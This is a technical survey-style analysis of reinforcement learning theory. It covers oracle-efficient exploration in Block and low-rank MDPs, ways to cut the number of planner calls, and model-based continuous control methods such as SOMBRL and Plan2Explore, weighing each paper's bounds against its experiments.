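Opt-AC is "efficient" only in a limited sense. In the example, it runs 1.6 × 10⁸ rounds with up to 45 regressions each, which would take about 230 years at one second per regression, even before multiplying by log|Θ|. It also requires ρ to cover the states that the optimal policy visits in each fitted model, and the margin shrinks with the square of the coverage constant C. Huang and colleagues call this requirement mild and suggest a uniform distribution. That may be reasonable for a few joint angles, but not for images, because most random pixel patterns look like static. If a fraction q of all patterns are images the robot could see, and the optimal policy visits only those, then C is at least 1/q, which is extremely large.

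### The Gym experiments

Huang and colleagues tested a practical variant on six simulated control tasks from Gym, a standard collection of environments. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method without an explicit model, on four random seeds per task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final scores, where higher scores are better.

| Task | SAC | Learned features | Learned features and bonus |
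|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2081 ± 465 | 2701 ± 663 | 1910 ± 422 |
| HalfCheetah | 4994 ± 99 | 6152 ± 657 | 6454 ± 479 |
| Hopper | 1316 ± 740 | 1449 ± 598 | 1431 ± 538 |
| Reacher | −4.81 ± 0.19 | −5.75 ± 0.85 | −3.86 ± 0.18 |
| Pendulum | 156 ± 3 | 153 ± 4 | 153 ± 3 |
| InvertedPendulum | −0.0028 | −0.0028 | −0.0029 |

Learned features with a bonus clearly beat SAC on HalfCheetah, by 29%, and on Reacher. The paper also reports that the bonus helped on Ant, but the average score there fell from 2701 without the bonus to 1910 with it. With four seeds and such large deviations, the differences on Ant and Hopper could easily be due to chance.

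The experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the code updates the policy with SAC's own rule after every training step and never runs the backward pass analysed in the proof. The tasks are also only approximately low-rank, and the theorem hasn't yet been extended to approximate models. Huang and colleagues prove that d ≈ 1/ζ² features can represent smooth transition densities to within ζ, but ζ = 0.01 would then require 10,000 features, making the factor d³ in the bound 10¹².

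### Why regression on single observations is not enough

Maximum likelihood is itself a demanding oracle, because the model it fits has to assign probabilities to whole images. For Block MDPs, theorists have looked for weaker oracles, the simplest of which is regression on single observations. The learner receives pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1 and the probability that y = 1 depends only on the hidden state φ⋆(x). It has to predict this probability for new observations. For example, y might record whether the robot reached its charging station within ten steps of seeing the image x.

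Any efficient algorithm for finding good policies in Block MDPs can also solve this regression problem, so assuming a regression oracle adds no further computational assumption. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) prove that such an oracle is not always enough to find good policies efficiently, under a cryptographic assumption about learning parities with noise. In that problem, a learner must find a secret string of n bits from samples. Each sample consists of a random string u and a bit indicating whether u and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. This bit is wrong with probability ½ − δ. The assumption is that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ as δ shrinks.

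They illustrate the idea with a two-step problem. The hidden state b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's action, also 0 or 1, is added to b to give the next state, with 1 + 1 = 0. To reach state 0 every time, the agent must choose the action equal to b. Each observation contains a noisy parity sample, with b added to its last bit, and an encrypted copy of b that only someone with the secret can read.

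In the regression problem, the labels carry information about b. If a label equals b, subtracting it leaves an ordinary parity sample with margin δ. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only compare the two observations from the same episode. Once the agent accounts for its own action, adding the observations cancels b, but it also combines two sources of noise and reduces the margin to 2δ². With δ = 0.01, just checking a guess at the secret takes on the order of 10,000 samples for regression and 25 million for exploration. Under the cryptographic assumption, the gap in computing time for finding the secret is much larger.

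In this small problem, random actions still reach each state half the time, so only near-perfect exploration is hard. The full proof uses longer episodes in which random actions fail. For any fixed power C, it gives a family of Block MDPs where exploring takes longer than regression by a factor of at least (HSA log|Φ|)^C. (The regression data must be of a kind that could arise in these environments.)

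Golowich and colleagues also prove a stronger result for an agent that knows its reward and can call a regression oracle. If certain encryption-like functions, called pseudorandom permutations, are hard to break, then some Block MDPs require such an agent to use either exponential time or exponentially accurate regression. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states, so the agent can't give the oracle labels that distinguish those states.

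Regression on single observations suffices in some special cases, including one-step episodes, deterministic transitions, and learning from a dataset that already covers everything any policy could reach.

### Regression on pairs of observations

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) identifies the oracle that exploration in Block MDPs requires. This oracle performs regression on pairs of observations. It is given triples (x₁, x₂, y), where the probability that y = 1 depends only on the hidden states φ⋆(x₁) and φ⋆(x₂), and it predicts that probability for new pairs. The goal of exploration is to find a policy cover, which is a set of policies that contains, for every hidden state and step, a policy that reaches the state at that step with probability within ε of the maximum.

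To explore with this oracle, the agent builds the cover one step at a time. Given policies that cover steps 1 to h, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each action a, it collects real pairs of successive observations, with label 1. It also makes fake pairs, with label 0, by taking the second observation from a separate episode.
2. It uses the oracle to predict which pairs are real. The ideal prediction is P(x′ | x, a)/(P(x′ | x, a) + F(x′)), where F(x′) is the probability of x′ among the fake pairs. The chance that a room produces this particular image appears in every term and cancels, so the prediction depends only on the hidden states.
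3. It picks an observation x̄ from step h+1 and creates a reward for reaching any observation that gets nearly the same predictions as x̄ from a sample of starting points. These observations come from the same hidden state, or from states that are equally likely to follow from every starting point, in relative terms.
4. It finds a policy for this reward, adds it to the cover, and repeats with observations whose predictions differ from those already used.

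Step 4 uses policy search by dynamic programming, which needs neither a planner nor a model of the images. The agent works backwards from step h. At each earlier step, it uses the existing cover to get there, tries random actions, follows the policy already chosen for later steps, and predicts the reward from the observation and action. This requires only regression on single observations, which the oracle for pairs can also do. The algorithm simplifies and extends HOMER, a 2020 algorithm that assumed the agent could reach every hidden state with a reasonable probability.

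The reduction in the other direction turns a regression problem into an environment to explore. For each triple (x₁, x₂, y), the agent first sees x₁ and chooses a number a between 0 and 1 as its guess for y. It then sees x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and otherwise a blank observation. Suppose y is 1 for 70% of the triples with certain hidden states and 0 for the rest. With a guess of 0.5, the agent sees x₂ 75% of the time, and with the best guess, 0.7, it sees x₂ 79% of the time. A policy that reaches a hidden state s as often as possible must therefore predict y accurately whenever x₂ comes from s.

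An exploration algorithm has to return such a policy for every hidden state. To predict y for a new pair, the learner uses regression on single observations to estimate each policy's squared error as a function of x₂, then applies the policy with the smallest estimated error to x₁.

Both reductions take polynomial time, so Rohatgi and Foster call regression on pairs a minimal oracle. The second reduction requires Φ to include two hidden states that the agent can always recognise, such as the blank observation.

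The accuracy that the exploration algorithm requires from the oracle is polynomial, but of very high degree. It includes the 64th power of ε/(4 + HS). With ten hidden states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this factor alone is about 10⁻¹⁹³.

### What resets and hidden-state labels change

An agent training in a computer simulation can often save its position and return to it. Rohatgi and Foster show that regression on single observations is then enough to explore any Block MDP. The agent saves a list of observations from step h. It repeatedly returns to a random one, takes a random action and sees the next observation x′. For each pair of saved observation and action, it learns to predict from x′ alone whether x′ came from that pair. The first observation no longer has to be an input because the starting points come from a fixed list. The predictions again depend only on the hidden state of x′, and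 the agent uses them to create rewards as before.

Together with Golowich and colleagues' result, this proves that resets can reduce computation. The oracle is also close to minimal, since Rohatgi and Foster show that exploration with resets requires at least the version of this regression with noiseless labels.

A simulator that reveals the hidden states during training helps too. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) points out that the agent can learn the decoder by ordinary supervised learning, using the hidden states as labels, which eliminates the computational gap between exploration and regression.

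### The same oracle fails for low-rank MDPs

For low-rank MDPs, the natural counterpart of regression on single observations is to predict quantities that are linear in unknown features of a state and action. Rohatgi and Foster prove that this kind of regression can be too weak even with resets. In their environments, the hidden state is 0 or 1, depending on which side of an unknown hyperplane the observation falls. The corresponding regression problem can be solved in polynomial time.

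Unlike in a Block MDP, the probability of the next observation can depend on every detail of that observation, not only on its hidden state. The step-by-step construction of rewards then fails because the image-specific factors no longer cancel. In the online shop, for example, how strongly a click suggests one starting page over another depends on the exact page clicked.

This doesn't rule out cleverer algorithms, so Rohatgi and Foster build environments that work like combination locks, with one unknown correct action at each step. The hyperplane nearly separates the observations that follow a correct sequence from the others, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish any of them from samples from one fixed distribution. The agent therefore can't tell whether its last action was right, and random guessing takes exponentially long. The proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors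 problem is hard, which follows from standard assumptions about lattices. Exploration stays hard even if the agent only has to reach each hidden state with a small polynomial fraction of the highest possible probability.

Rohatgi and Foster suggest that an oracle for predicting ratios of transition probabilities might fill the gap. They leave open whether low-rank MDPs need an oracle that works even when no function in the class fits the labels exactly.

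### What this means for the planning oracle

A planning oracle would not help in any of these hard environments. An agent that knew the decoder of a Block MDP could reduce it to a table of S hidden states and solve it by value iteration. The lower bounds of Golowich and colleagues therefore still hold, up to polynomial factors, if the agent also has an ordinary planner. The agent can't efficiently obtain a model to give to the planner. In factored MDPs, the difficulty is instead planning, since a few million steps of data can determine a model that no known planner can solve.

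For low-rank and Block MDPs, then, a planning oracle is a mild assumption, and the estimation oracle deserves more scrutiny. FLAMBE explores every low-rank MDP in polynomial time, given one oracle that fits models by maximum likelihood and another that samples from them. At least one of these oracles must therefore be intractable on the combination-lock environments, even though ordinary regression is easy there. The label "oracle-efficient" doesn't distinguish FLAMBE from Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm, whose oracle is provably no harder than exploration itself.

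Regression can also replace the planner after exploration in a Block MDP. Data collected with a policy cover reach every hidden state that matters, and learning from such data is one of the special cases that Golowich and colleagues reduce to regression on single observations. The agent can store the data and run a new series of regressions for each reward, without a model that predicts images.

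## Reducing the number of calls to the planner

If each call to the planner takes a minute, planning once per episode for a million episodes takes almost two years. This section's example has 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 steps and T = 1,000,000 episodes. The total reward in each episode is at most 1. Call counts omit constants unless noted.

Optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI plan once per episode because every episode changes the visit counts, and with them the bonuses. Posterior sampling also plans once per episode, because it draws a new model each time. Much of this planning is unnecessary. If the agent keeps its policy until some visit count doubles, its bonuses are at most about √2 times as large as up-to-date ones, which increases regret by only a constant factor. Under this rule, the agent changes its policy about SAH log₂T times, according to *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch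 Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). That is 200,000 changes in the example, so the agent may still plan once every five episodes.

### Changing the policy rarely and planning rarely

Much of the research in this area counts policy changes, known as the switching cost, and ignores planner calls. Policy changes matter when deployment is expensive. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, mention recommendation systems that collect millions of data points in minutes but need weeks to deploy a new policy. An algorithm can change its policy rarely and still do a huge amount of planning:

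- Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process*, need only about dH log T policy changes with d features. According to Hu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on double oracle efficiency, the algorithm still fits a model and plans in every episode.
- Qiao and colleagues need HSA log log T changes, and prove that no algorithm with √T regret can do better by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm starts with a list of all deterministic policies and repeatedly removes those with clearly inferior estimated values. The list has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries in the example.
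- Zhang and colleagues need only about H + log log T changes. This is compatible with the previous lower bound because they count a random mixture of policies as one policy, while Qiao and colleagues count deterministic policies. But computing one of these mixtures takes T³ planning problems, or 10¹⁸.

The algorithm in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) keeps a sample of its past data alongside the full history and recomputes its policy only when that sample changes. Q-learning needs no planner, and *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version with near-optimal regret in which the number of policy changes grows only logarithmically with T.

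### One planning problem for every state and action

Qian, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2024), in *Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, set out to reduce the number of calls to an estimation oracle. The agent has a class 𝓜 of candidate models that contains the true one. It collects n episodes, drawing the policy for each independently from one fixed distribution p. An offline estimation oracle then returns a model M̂ with

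average over π from p of D²(M̂(π), M(π)) ≤ about log(|𝓜|/δ)/n,

where M(π) is the distribution of whole episodes under π and D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Maximum likelihood satisfies this. An online oracle would have to stay accurate while the agent chose each policy in light of earlier data, and Hu and colleagues note that such oracles exist only for fairly limited model classes.

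An offline oracle requires the agent to keep p fixed for long stretches, so estimation is also rare. Qian and colleagues' algorithm needs about H log log T estimation calls if T is known in advance. Simchi-Levi and Xu had earlier achieved log log T calls for single-step problems.

The planning is much heavier. In each stretch, the agent finds a separate policy for every state-action pair, the one that maximises

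(probability of visiting the pair at step h) / (SA + η × estimated regret),

where η sets the price of regret. It then plays these policies at random, favouring those with low estimated regret. It also has to decide which estimated transitions are reliable enough to use, and this decision involves a maximum over all policies for every combination of state, action and next state. Hu and colleagues therefore count HS²A log log T planner calls. With four epochs, that is 4 million in the example, four times as many as planning after every episode.

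This count seems too high. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues reuse the policies already found for each pair to decide which transitions to trust, which leaves SA problems per stretch, or 40,000 in total. But both counts assume an ordinary MDP. Qian and colleagues also allow the environment to depend on a context, such as a patient's age, in which case the agent has to solve these problems again for every new context.

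The same method can explore without a reward. It needs H⁷S⁴A³ log|𝓜|/ε² episodes but only two epochs, so it makes about 2H estimation calls. RF-Express needs far fewer episodes in a finite MDP but plans before every episode.

### One planning problem for every step

Hu and colleagues replace the separate policies with a single mixture. They divide the T episodes into epochs of growing length, and each epoch into H equal segments, one for each step of the episode. Segment h of epoch m goes as follows:

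1. The planner finds the mixture of policies p that maximises

   V̂_{m−1}(p) + (1/η_m) Σ log(d̃_h(s, a; p) + β_m), summing over all states and actions.

V̂_{m−1} is the value in the model from the previous epoch, and d̃_h is the estimated probability of visiting the pair at step h, using only trusted transitions from the current epoch. Before each episode of the segment, the agent draws one complete policy from p and follows it to the end. The estimation oracle then fits a model to the segment's data, and the agent keeps only the part for step h. The agent trusts a transition if the mixture it has just played makes that transition with an estimated probability above a threshold.

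After H segments, the agent assembles the H parts into a model for the next epoch. The segments have to come in order because the agent can't aim for particular states at step h until it has estimated the transitions that lead there.

The second term of the objective is the log-barrier used for coverage in reward-agnostic exploration, so the planner balances reward against coverage. The same argument as in that setting shows that any other policy π visits each pair at most SA + η_m × (estimated regret of π) times as often as p does, apart from a small correction for β_m. Suppose η_m is 10,000. Since SA is 1,000, the bound is 1,000 for a policy with no estimated regret and 2,000 for one with an estimated regret of 0.1. The weaker guarantee for the worse policy is acceptable because the agent needs less precision to reject a bad policy than to choose among good ones.

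Trusting only common transitions limits the overestimation in d̃. The estimated probability of a trusted transition is at most (1 + 1/H)² times the true one, so the overestimation over an episode is at most a factor of e². Deciding which transitions to trust requires only the mixture already played and no further planning.

Together, these properties make the error in a good policy's value shrink like 1/√n, where n is the segment length. The agent sets 1/η_m in proportion to the error from the previous epoch, which keeps its regret per episode at about the same level.

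### Why the number of epochs grows as log log T

Let B = T/H be the total number of episodes available for each step. If the previous epoch had segments of length n, a segment of length m in the next epoch has regret of order m/√n, which stays within √B as long as m is at most √(Bn). Setting m = √(Bn) replaces the ratio B/n with its square root. A ratio of 100,000, for example, falls to about 316, then 18, then 4. For any B, the ratio reaches a constant after about log₂log₂B epochs. Each epoch adds regret of order H√B = √(HT), so the total regret is of order √T, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

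In Hu and colleagues' schedule, the segments of the first m epochs have a combined length per step of

τ_m = 2B^(1−2^(−m)),

as long as this is at most B/2. One last epoch uses up the remaining episodes. For the example, τ₁ = 632, τ₂ = 11,247 and τ₃ = 47,427. The next value would be 97,394, which is more than 50,000, so the fourth epoch is the last.

| Epoch | Episodes per segment | Episodes in the epoch | Planner calls |
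|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 6,320 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,615 | 106,150 | 10 |
| 3 | 36,180 | 361,800 | 10 |
| 4 | 52,573 | 525,730 | 10 |

The agent therefore makes 40 planner calls instead of a million, and 40 estimation calls. At one minute per call, planning takes 40 minutes. A trillion episodes would need only one more epoch. If the agent doesn't know T in advance, it doubles τ_m each epoch, which takes 17 epochs and 170 calls.

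However, the regret bound is useless at this scale. It contains the factor 10,000(H+1)⁵S⁵A⁵, and in the example it exceeds the trivial bound T until there are more than 10⁶⁰ episodes. The prescribed parameters don't work either. With δ = 0.01, the threshold for trusting a transition is above 30 in every epoch, and no probability exceeds 1, so the agent would discard every transition and deliberately explore only at the first step. Anyone running the algorithm would have to tune these parameters, and the theorem would no longer apply.

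Ignoring constants, the new bound is larger than the 2024 bound by a factor of about S⁴A^4.5H², or 3 × 10¹⁴ in the example. There is little to gain from planning less in the example, because a million passes of value iteration take under two minutes. Planning in a finite MDP takes a lot of compute when S is large, but that is also where the new regret bound is weakest.

### What one call has to do

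An ordinary planner receives one model and one reward, but the log-barrier, like entropy, is not an ordinary reward. If both terms of the objective used the same model, the problem would still be manageable, because the visit frequencies that policies can produce in one model satisfy linear constraints. The standard interior-point methods that Hu and colleagues recommend can maximise a concave function over these frequencies.

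But the value comes from the previous epoch's model and the visit frequencies from the current one. A policy has different visit frequencies in the two models, and requiring both sets of frequencies to come from the same policy is not a linear constraint. Backward induction also fails, because when the best action in a state differs between the models, the right compromise depends on how likely the policy is to reach that state in each model. Those probabilities depend on the actions at earlier steps, which backward induction chooses later.

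Even after replacing the logarithm with a linear approximation, the planner has to find a single policy that maximises a weighted sum of returns in two models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this is easy when the models share their transition probabilities, since one can add the rewards, but may be infeasible when they don't. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding the best single policy for a set of MDPs is NP-hard, even approximately, for three or more steps. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves hardness with only two sets of transition probabilities, but for the worse of the two outcomes instead of a weighted sum. None of these results settles the case of two models and a weighted sum, so it is unclear whether Hu and colleagues' oracle can be implemented efficiently.

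The 2024 algorithm has the same difficulty because its ratio also combines two models. Qian and colleagues give a linear program for it, but the constraints allow the visit frequencies in the two models to come from different policies, so the program solves an easier problem than the one in their algorithm.

The call counts in the table consequently measure different amounts of work.

| Algorithm | Planner calls in the example | Work in one call |
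|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | 1,000,000 | One backward pass |
| Replanning when a count doubles | up to 200,000 | One backward pass |
| Qian and colleagues, as Hu and colleagues count | 4,000,000 | Maximise a ratio across two models |
| Qian and colleagues, with reuse | 40,000 | Maximise a ratio across two models |
| Hu and colleagues | 40 | Find a whole mixture, with a log-barrier, across two models |

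A single call in the last row may return a mixture of up to SA + 2 policies, which is 1,002 here. If finding each policy required solving one ordinary planning problem, the 40 calls would require solving about 40,000, the same as in the row above. The oracle must also find the exact maximum, because the theorem does not allow for an error ε_opt.

An agent that plans rarely may still change its policy often, because it draws a new policy from the mixture before every episode. Here it may change its policy almost a million times. It could avoid most of these changes by drawing all the policies for a segment in advance and playing identical ones in a row.

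### Linear MDPs

Hu and colleagues extend the algorithm to linear MDPs with infinitely many states. The planner maximises the logarithm of the determinant of a d × d matrix instead of the log-barrier. This determinant is large when the policy visits states and actions with varied features. Each epoch needs one extra planner call, so the example takes 44. The regret grows as T^(3/4). Ignoring all other factors, this gives an average shortfall of 0.03 per episode over a million episodes, compared with 0.001 for √T regret.

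The loss comes mainly from the states that the agent discards as too rarely visited. The threshold for discarding a state is about 1/√n. With S states, the discarded ones would have a total probability of at most S/√n, but this bound is useless when S is infinite. Hu and colleagues instead assume that

Σ √‖μ(s′)‖ ≤ c, summing over all next states s′,

where μ(s′) is the vector of unknown coefficients for s′ in the linear model. The discarded probability at each step is then at most c times the square root of the threshold, or c/n^(1/4). An error of this size in every value leads to regret of T^(3/4).

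Treating rare states better would not be enough to reach √T, because the errors for the states that the agent keeps also add up over an infinite set, and the proof bounds their sum only by about n^(−1/3). That bound would give T^(2/3). Gao and colleagues' algorithm achieves √T in linear MDPs, so the environments themselves do not rule it out. Whether an agent can achieve √T with so few oracle calls is an open problem.

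The assumption about c also limits which problems with infinitely many states the result covers. If an action can lead to any of a million states with equal probability, c is about 1,000. The regret bound grows with the fifth power of c, so it gains a factor of about 10¹⁵. The result is therefore useful only when most of the probability falls on a small number of next states.

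## Continuous control with learned dynamics

A robot's joint angles and motor torques are real numbers, so a table of transition probabilities can't describe its dynamics. Researchers usually write them as

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + noise,

where x is the state, u is the control (the action), and f is an unknown function. The agent estimates f from data, and also needs to know how far to trust the estimate at each point.

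In theoretical work, the estimate is usually a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a function called the kernel measures similarity. After n episodes it gives a mean prediction μ_n(x, u) and an uncertainty σ_n(x, u). Suppose the noise has standard deviation s and every point has similarity 1 to itself. Then m observations of one point reduce the uncertainty there to about s/√m, much as m visits to a state-action pair do in a finite MDP. With enough observations, the uncertainty at a second point whose similarity to the first is 0.99 also falls, from 1 to about 0.14. For larger systems, practitioners train an ensemble of neural networks on the same data and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

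Planning on a grid also becomes impractical when the state has many variables. A pendulum has two, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10⁴ cells, and value iteration is easy. A standard simulated humanoid has 67, so its grid would have 10¹³⁴ cells. For such systems, practitioners instead use a trajectory optimiser, which searches for a good sequence of controls from the current state, or train a neural network policy on episodes simulated in the model. Either search can stop at a local optimum, and nobody can measure ε_opt because the best achievable value in the model is unknown.

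### How planners exploit model errors

A learned model is accurate near its data but may be badly wrong elsewhere, so an exact planner can do worse than one that searches only near the data. Suppose 1,000 policies stay near the data and each has a true value of 50, while another 1,000 leave the data and each has a true value of 20. The model's errors in these values are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first group and 15 for the second. The highest predicted value is then about 53 in the first group and 69 in the second. An exact planner picks a policy from the second group and gets 20. A planner that searches only near the data gets 50, even though its ε_opt is about 15.

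This is called model exploitation. The usual bound on a planner's loss, 2Δ + ε_opt, still holds, but Δ is the largest error over all policies, which is about 49 here. Low prediction error on the recorded data doesn't make Δ small, and better planning can make the real result worse.

Replanning after every step helps somewhat. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) point out in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* that such a planner suffers less from model errors than a policy trained entirely in the model, because it sees the true state at each step. An agent that is still collecting data can also correct the model by trying the policy whose return the model overestimates.

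### Planners that choose the dynamics

The first regret bounds for this kind of nonlinear control assumed a very strong planner. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, take f(x, u) = Wφ(x, u), where the agent knows the features φ and has to learn the matrix W. Their algorithm, LC³, keeps a confidence set of matrices. Before each episode, it finds the policy and matrix that together give the lowest predicted cost. This search is NP-hard in general, so they assume an oracle for it. With d features, d_x state variables and costs of at most 1 per step, the regret over K episodes is at most about

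√(d(d + d_x)H³K)

when d + d_x ≥ H.

The bound is not exponential in H, even though errors can grow exponentially in an unstable system. If deviations grow by 20% per step, an error is 83 million times larger after 100 steps. Noise limits the effect of prediction errors on the expected cost. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a prediction is off by 0.01. The true and predicted distributions of the next state then overlap by about 96%, so the error changes the expected future cost by at most 4% of its maximum, however unstable the system is. Less noise reduces the overlap, but it also makes the estimate of W more precise, and the regret bound depends only logarithmically on the noise level.

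The experiments used posterior sampling with an ordinary trajectory optimiser, rather than LC³ as analysed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this optimiser scored 2,996 with the true dynamics and the full method scored −1,017, which suggests that the learned model was the main problem. Kakade and colleagues blame the fixed random features. In another task, a simulated arm and hand had to pick up an object with unknown properties. The features were the predictions of six simulators set up with different guesses about the object, much as in a linear mixture MDP, and the agent succeeded within ten attempts.

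Curi and colleagues make the optimistic search practical in their algorithm H-UCRL. They write the plausible dynamics as

μ(x, u) + βσ(x, u)η(x), with every entry of η between −1 and 1,

where β sets the width of the confidence interval. An ordinary planner can treat η as extra controls, and the agent carries out only the real ones. DORL uses a similar trick in factored MDPs when its planner chooses a target state. But there is one extra control for each state variable, so the humanoid's 21 controls become 88. The regret bound also contains a factor that is exponential in H, because the proof follows how far the imagined and real trajectories drift apart and does not use the overlap argument.

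A 2020 pendulum experiment shows why optimism matters. The agent received a reward only for swinging the pendulum up, and a penalty for using the motor. With the largest penalty, only H-UCRL, the optimistic method, succeeded. Agents that maximised the average return over plausible models learned to keep still. Posterior sampling also failed, probably because one sampled network may be optimistic in one region and pessimistic in the next. On two robot-arm tasks with more informative rewards, all the methods did equally well.

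### SOMBRL: uncertainty as a reward

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, show that the planner doesn't have to choose the dynamics at all. Before each episode, the agent maximises

J_n(π) = expected Σ { r(x_t, u_t) + λ_n ‖σ_n(x_t, u_t)‖ }, summing over the H steps,

in the single model x_{t+1} = μ_n(x_t, u_t) + noise. This is the continuous counterpart of the exploration bonus in UCBVI, and any planner can attempt it.

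The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability every coordinate of f lies within βσ_n of μ_n everywhere. By the overlap argument, the value of any policy in the model then differs from its real value by at most λ_n times the total uncertainty along its path, where

λ_n = CH(1 + √d_x)β/s

and C bounds both the reward and the uncertainty at each step. Adding this amount makes J_n(π) at least the real value of π, for every policy. The agent's shortfall in an episode is therefore at most (2λ_n + λ_n²) times the total uncertainty it meets in the real system. The squared term appears because the proof treats uncertainty as a second reward, whose total in the model also differs from its real total.

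Summed over K episodes, the regret is at most about

H³Γ^(3/2)√K,

where Γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much the data could reveal about f. Sukhija and colleagues note that the bound for LC³ is smaller by a factor of √Γ. It is also smaller by a factor of H^(3/2).

For the squared exponential kernel, Γ grows like the logarithm of the number of observations raised to the power d_x + d_u + 1, where d_u is the number of controls. This exponent is 89 for the humanoid. Even with three state variables, one control and 100 steps, the SOMBRL bound drops below the largest possible regret, HK, only after more than 10³⁷ episodes, ignoring constants, and the LC³ bound does so after about 10¹⁹. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher dynamics, the published rates for Γ guarantee that average regret vanishes only if the kernel's smoothness parameter exceeds d_x + d_u. With a common choice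 of 5/2, the guarantee covers at most two state and control variables in total.

The paper proves bounds of similar form for discounted rewards and, if every policy keeps the system stable, for an agent that never resets. Sukhija and colleagues report an exponential improvement over H-UCRL for noise that need not be Gaussian. Their rate in K is better, but λ_n now contains a constant raised to the power H − 1, so the bound can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

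The theorem also assumes exact planning. With an approximate planner, the same proof adds ε_opt to each episode's shortfall, without multiplying it by the horizon. But ε_opt is now an error in J_n, which can be much larger than the reward. In the system with three state variables, setting C = 1, β = 3 and s = 0.1 gives λ_n ≈ 8,200. If the uncertainty averages 0.1 per step, the bonuses add up to 82,000, and a planner within 1% of the maximum could fall short by 820, while the total reward is at most 100.

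### Experiments with SOMBRL

With Gaussian processes, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL and planning without a bonus on Pendulum and MountainCar, two small control tasks. Training on Pendulum took 30 minutes, compared with 90 for H-UCRL. Sukhija and colleagues then added the bonus to three existing algorithms, running five seeds per task:

- MBPO trains a policy on real and simulated transitions. With the bonus, it solved versions of MountainCar and CartPole with sparse rewards, where two variants without it failed. It also learned to control the humanoid. Training time rose from 9.6 to 13.7 minutes per 100,000 steps.
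- Dreamer trains a policy in a model learned from images. The bonus made little difference on most tasks, but it helped on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer scored nothing. On two others, Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard, plain Dreamer learned faster. Training took about 10% longer with the bonus.
- SimFSVGD learns a neural network model with help from a rough physical simulation. The task was to park a real radio-controlled car by drifting, with a reward only near the target. The agent learned this in 20 episodes with the bonus. Without it, only one attempt in five worked, and in the rest the car learned to stay where it was.

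These results are good evidence that the bonus helps when rewards are sparse or actions are penalized. They provide much less evidence about the theorem, because the experiments depart from nearly all of its assumptions.

| | Regret theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Gaussian process with a suitable fixed kernel | Gaussian process with a fitted kernel, or neural networks |
| Weight λ_n | The formula above | 10, automatic tuning, or a decline from 0.5 to 0 over ten episodes |
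| Planner | Exact maximum | Trajectory optimiser or trained policy |
| Observations | The full state | The full state or images |

Calibration is the most important gap. Curi and colleagues note that neural networks are not calibrated in general, though they can be recalibrated. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* that even a Gaussian process loses its calibration if the system changes. Old data keep the uncertainty low while the predictions become wrong, so the bonus no longer leads the agent to check them. Their remedy is to discard old data, either at regular resets or with a sliding window. If the total change in the dynamics is small enough, the regret then grows roughly as K^(3/4). In their experiment with a car whose maximum throttle gradually fell, SOMBRL could no longer park after 30 episodes, but the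 version with resets could.

### Exploring without a reward

If the reward is zero, the SOMBRL agent plans only to reduce its uncertainty. Plan2Explore, introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), had already done this with neural networks. It learned a compact model from camera images and trained five small networks to predict the next image's features. The variance of their predictions was the exploration reward. Prediction error would be a worse reward because it stays high on random static, so an agent could keep watching static forever. With enough data, the five networks all predict the same average, and the variance vanishes.

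After a million steps of exploration, the agent received a reward function and trained a policy entirely in its learned model. On 20 simulated control tasks, it performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had seen the rewards throughout training. The result is experimental, and there is no bound on the loss for a new reward.

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) gave a theory for a related algorithm, OPAX, in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*. Its reward is the sum of log(1 + σ²/s²) over the state variables, an upper bound on the information a step can provide about f. They prove that the uncertainty converges to zero for Gaussian process dynamics. But OPAX uses H-UCRL's extra controls, and the largest system they tested had 58 state variables.

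The SOMBRL paper proves that these extra controls are unnecessary. If the agent plans in the mean model with only ‖σ_n‖ as its reward, the largest total uncertainty that any policy can accumulate in the real system falls as √(Γ³/K). By the same inequality as before, a policy that accumulates little uncertainty in the mean model can't accumulate much more in the real system, even if the model is wrong about where the policy goes.

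Multiplying this uncertainty by λ_K bounds the error in the value of every policy under every bounded reward. Since λ_K grows like √Γ, preparing for all rewards takes on the order of Γ⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring powers of H and other constants. An ordinary planner then loses at most 2ε + ε_opt. This is the reward-free guarantee from finite MDPs, with Γ replacing the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee here applies to Plan2Explore only by analogy, because ensembles may not be calibrated and Plan2Explore rewards variance instead of standard deviation.

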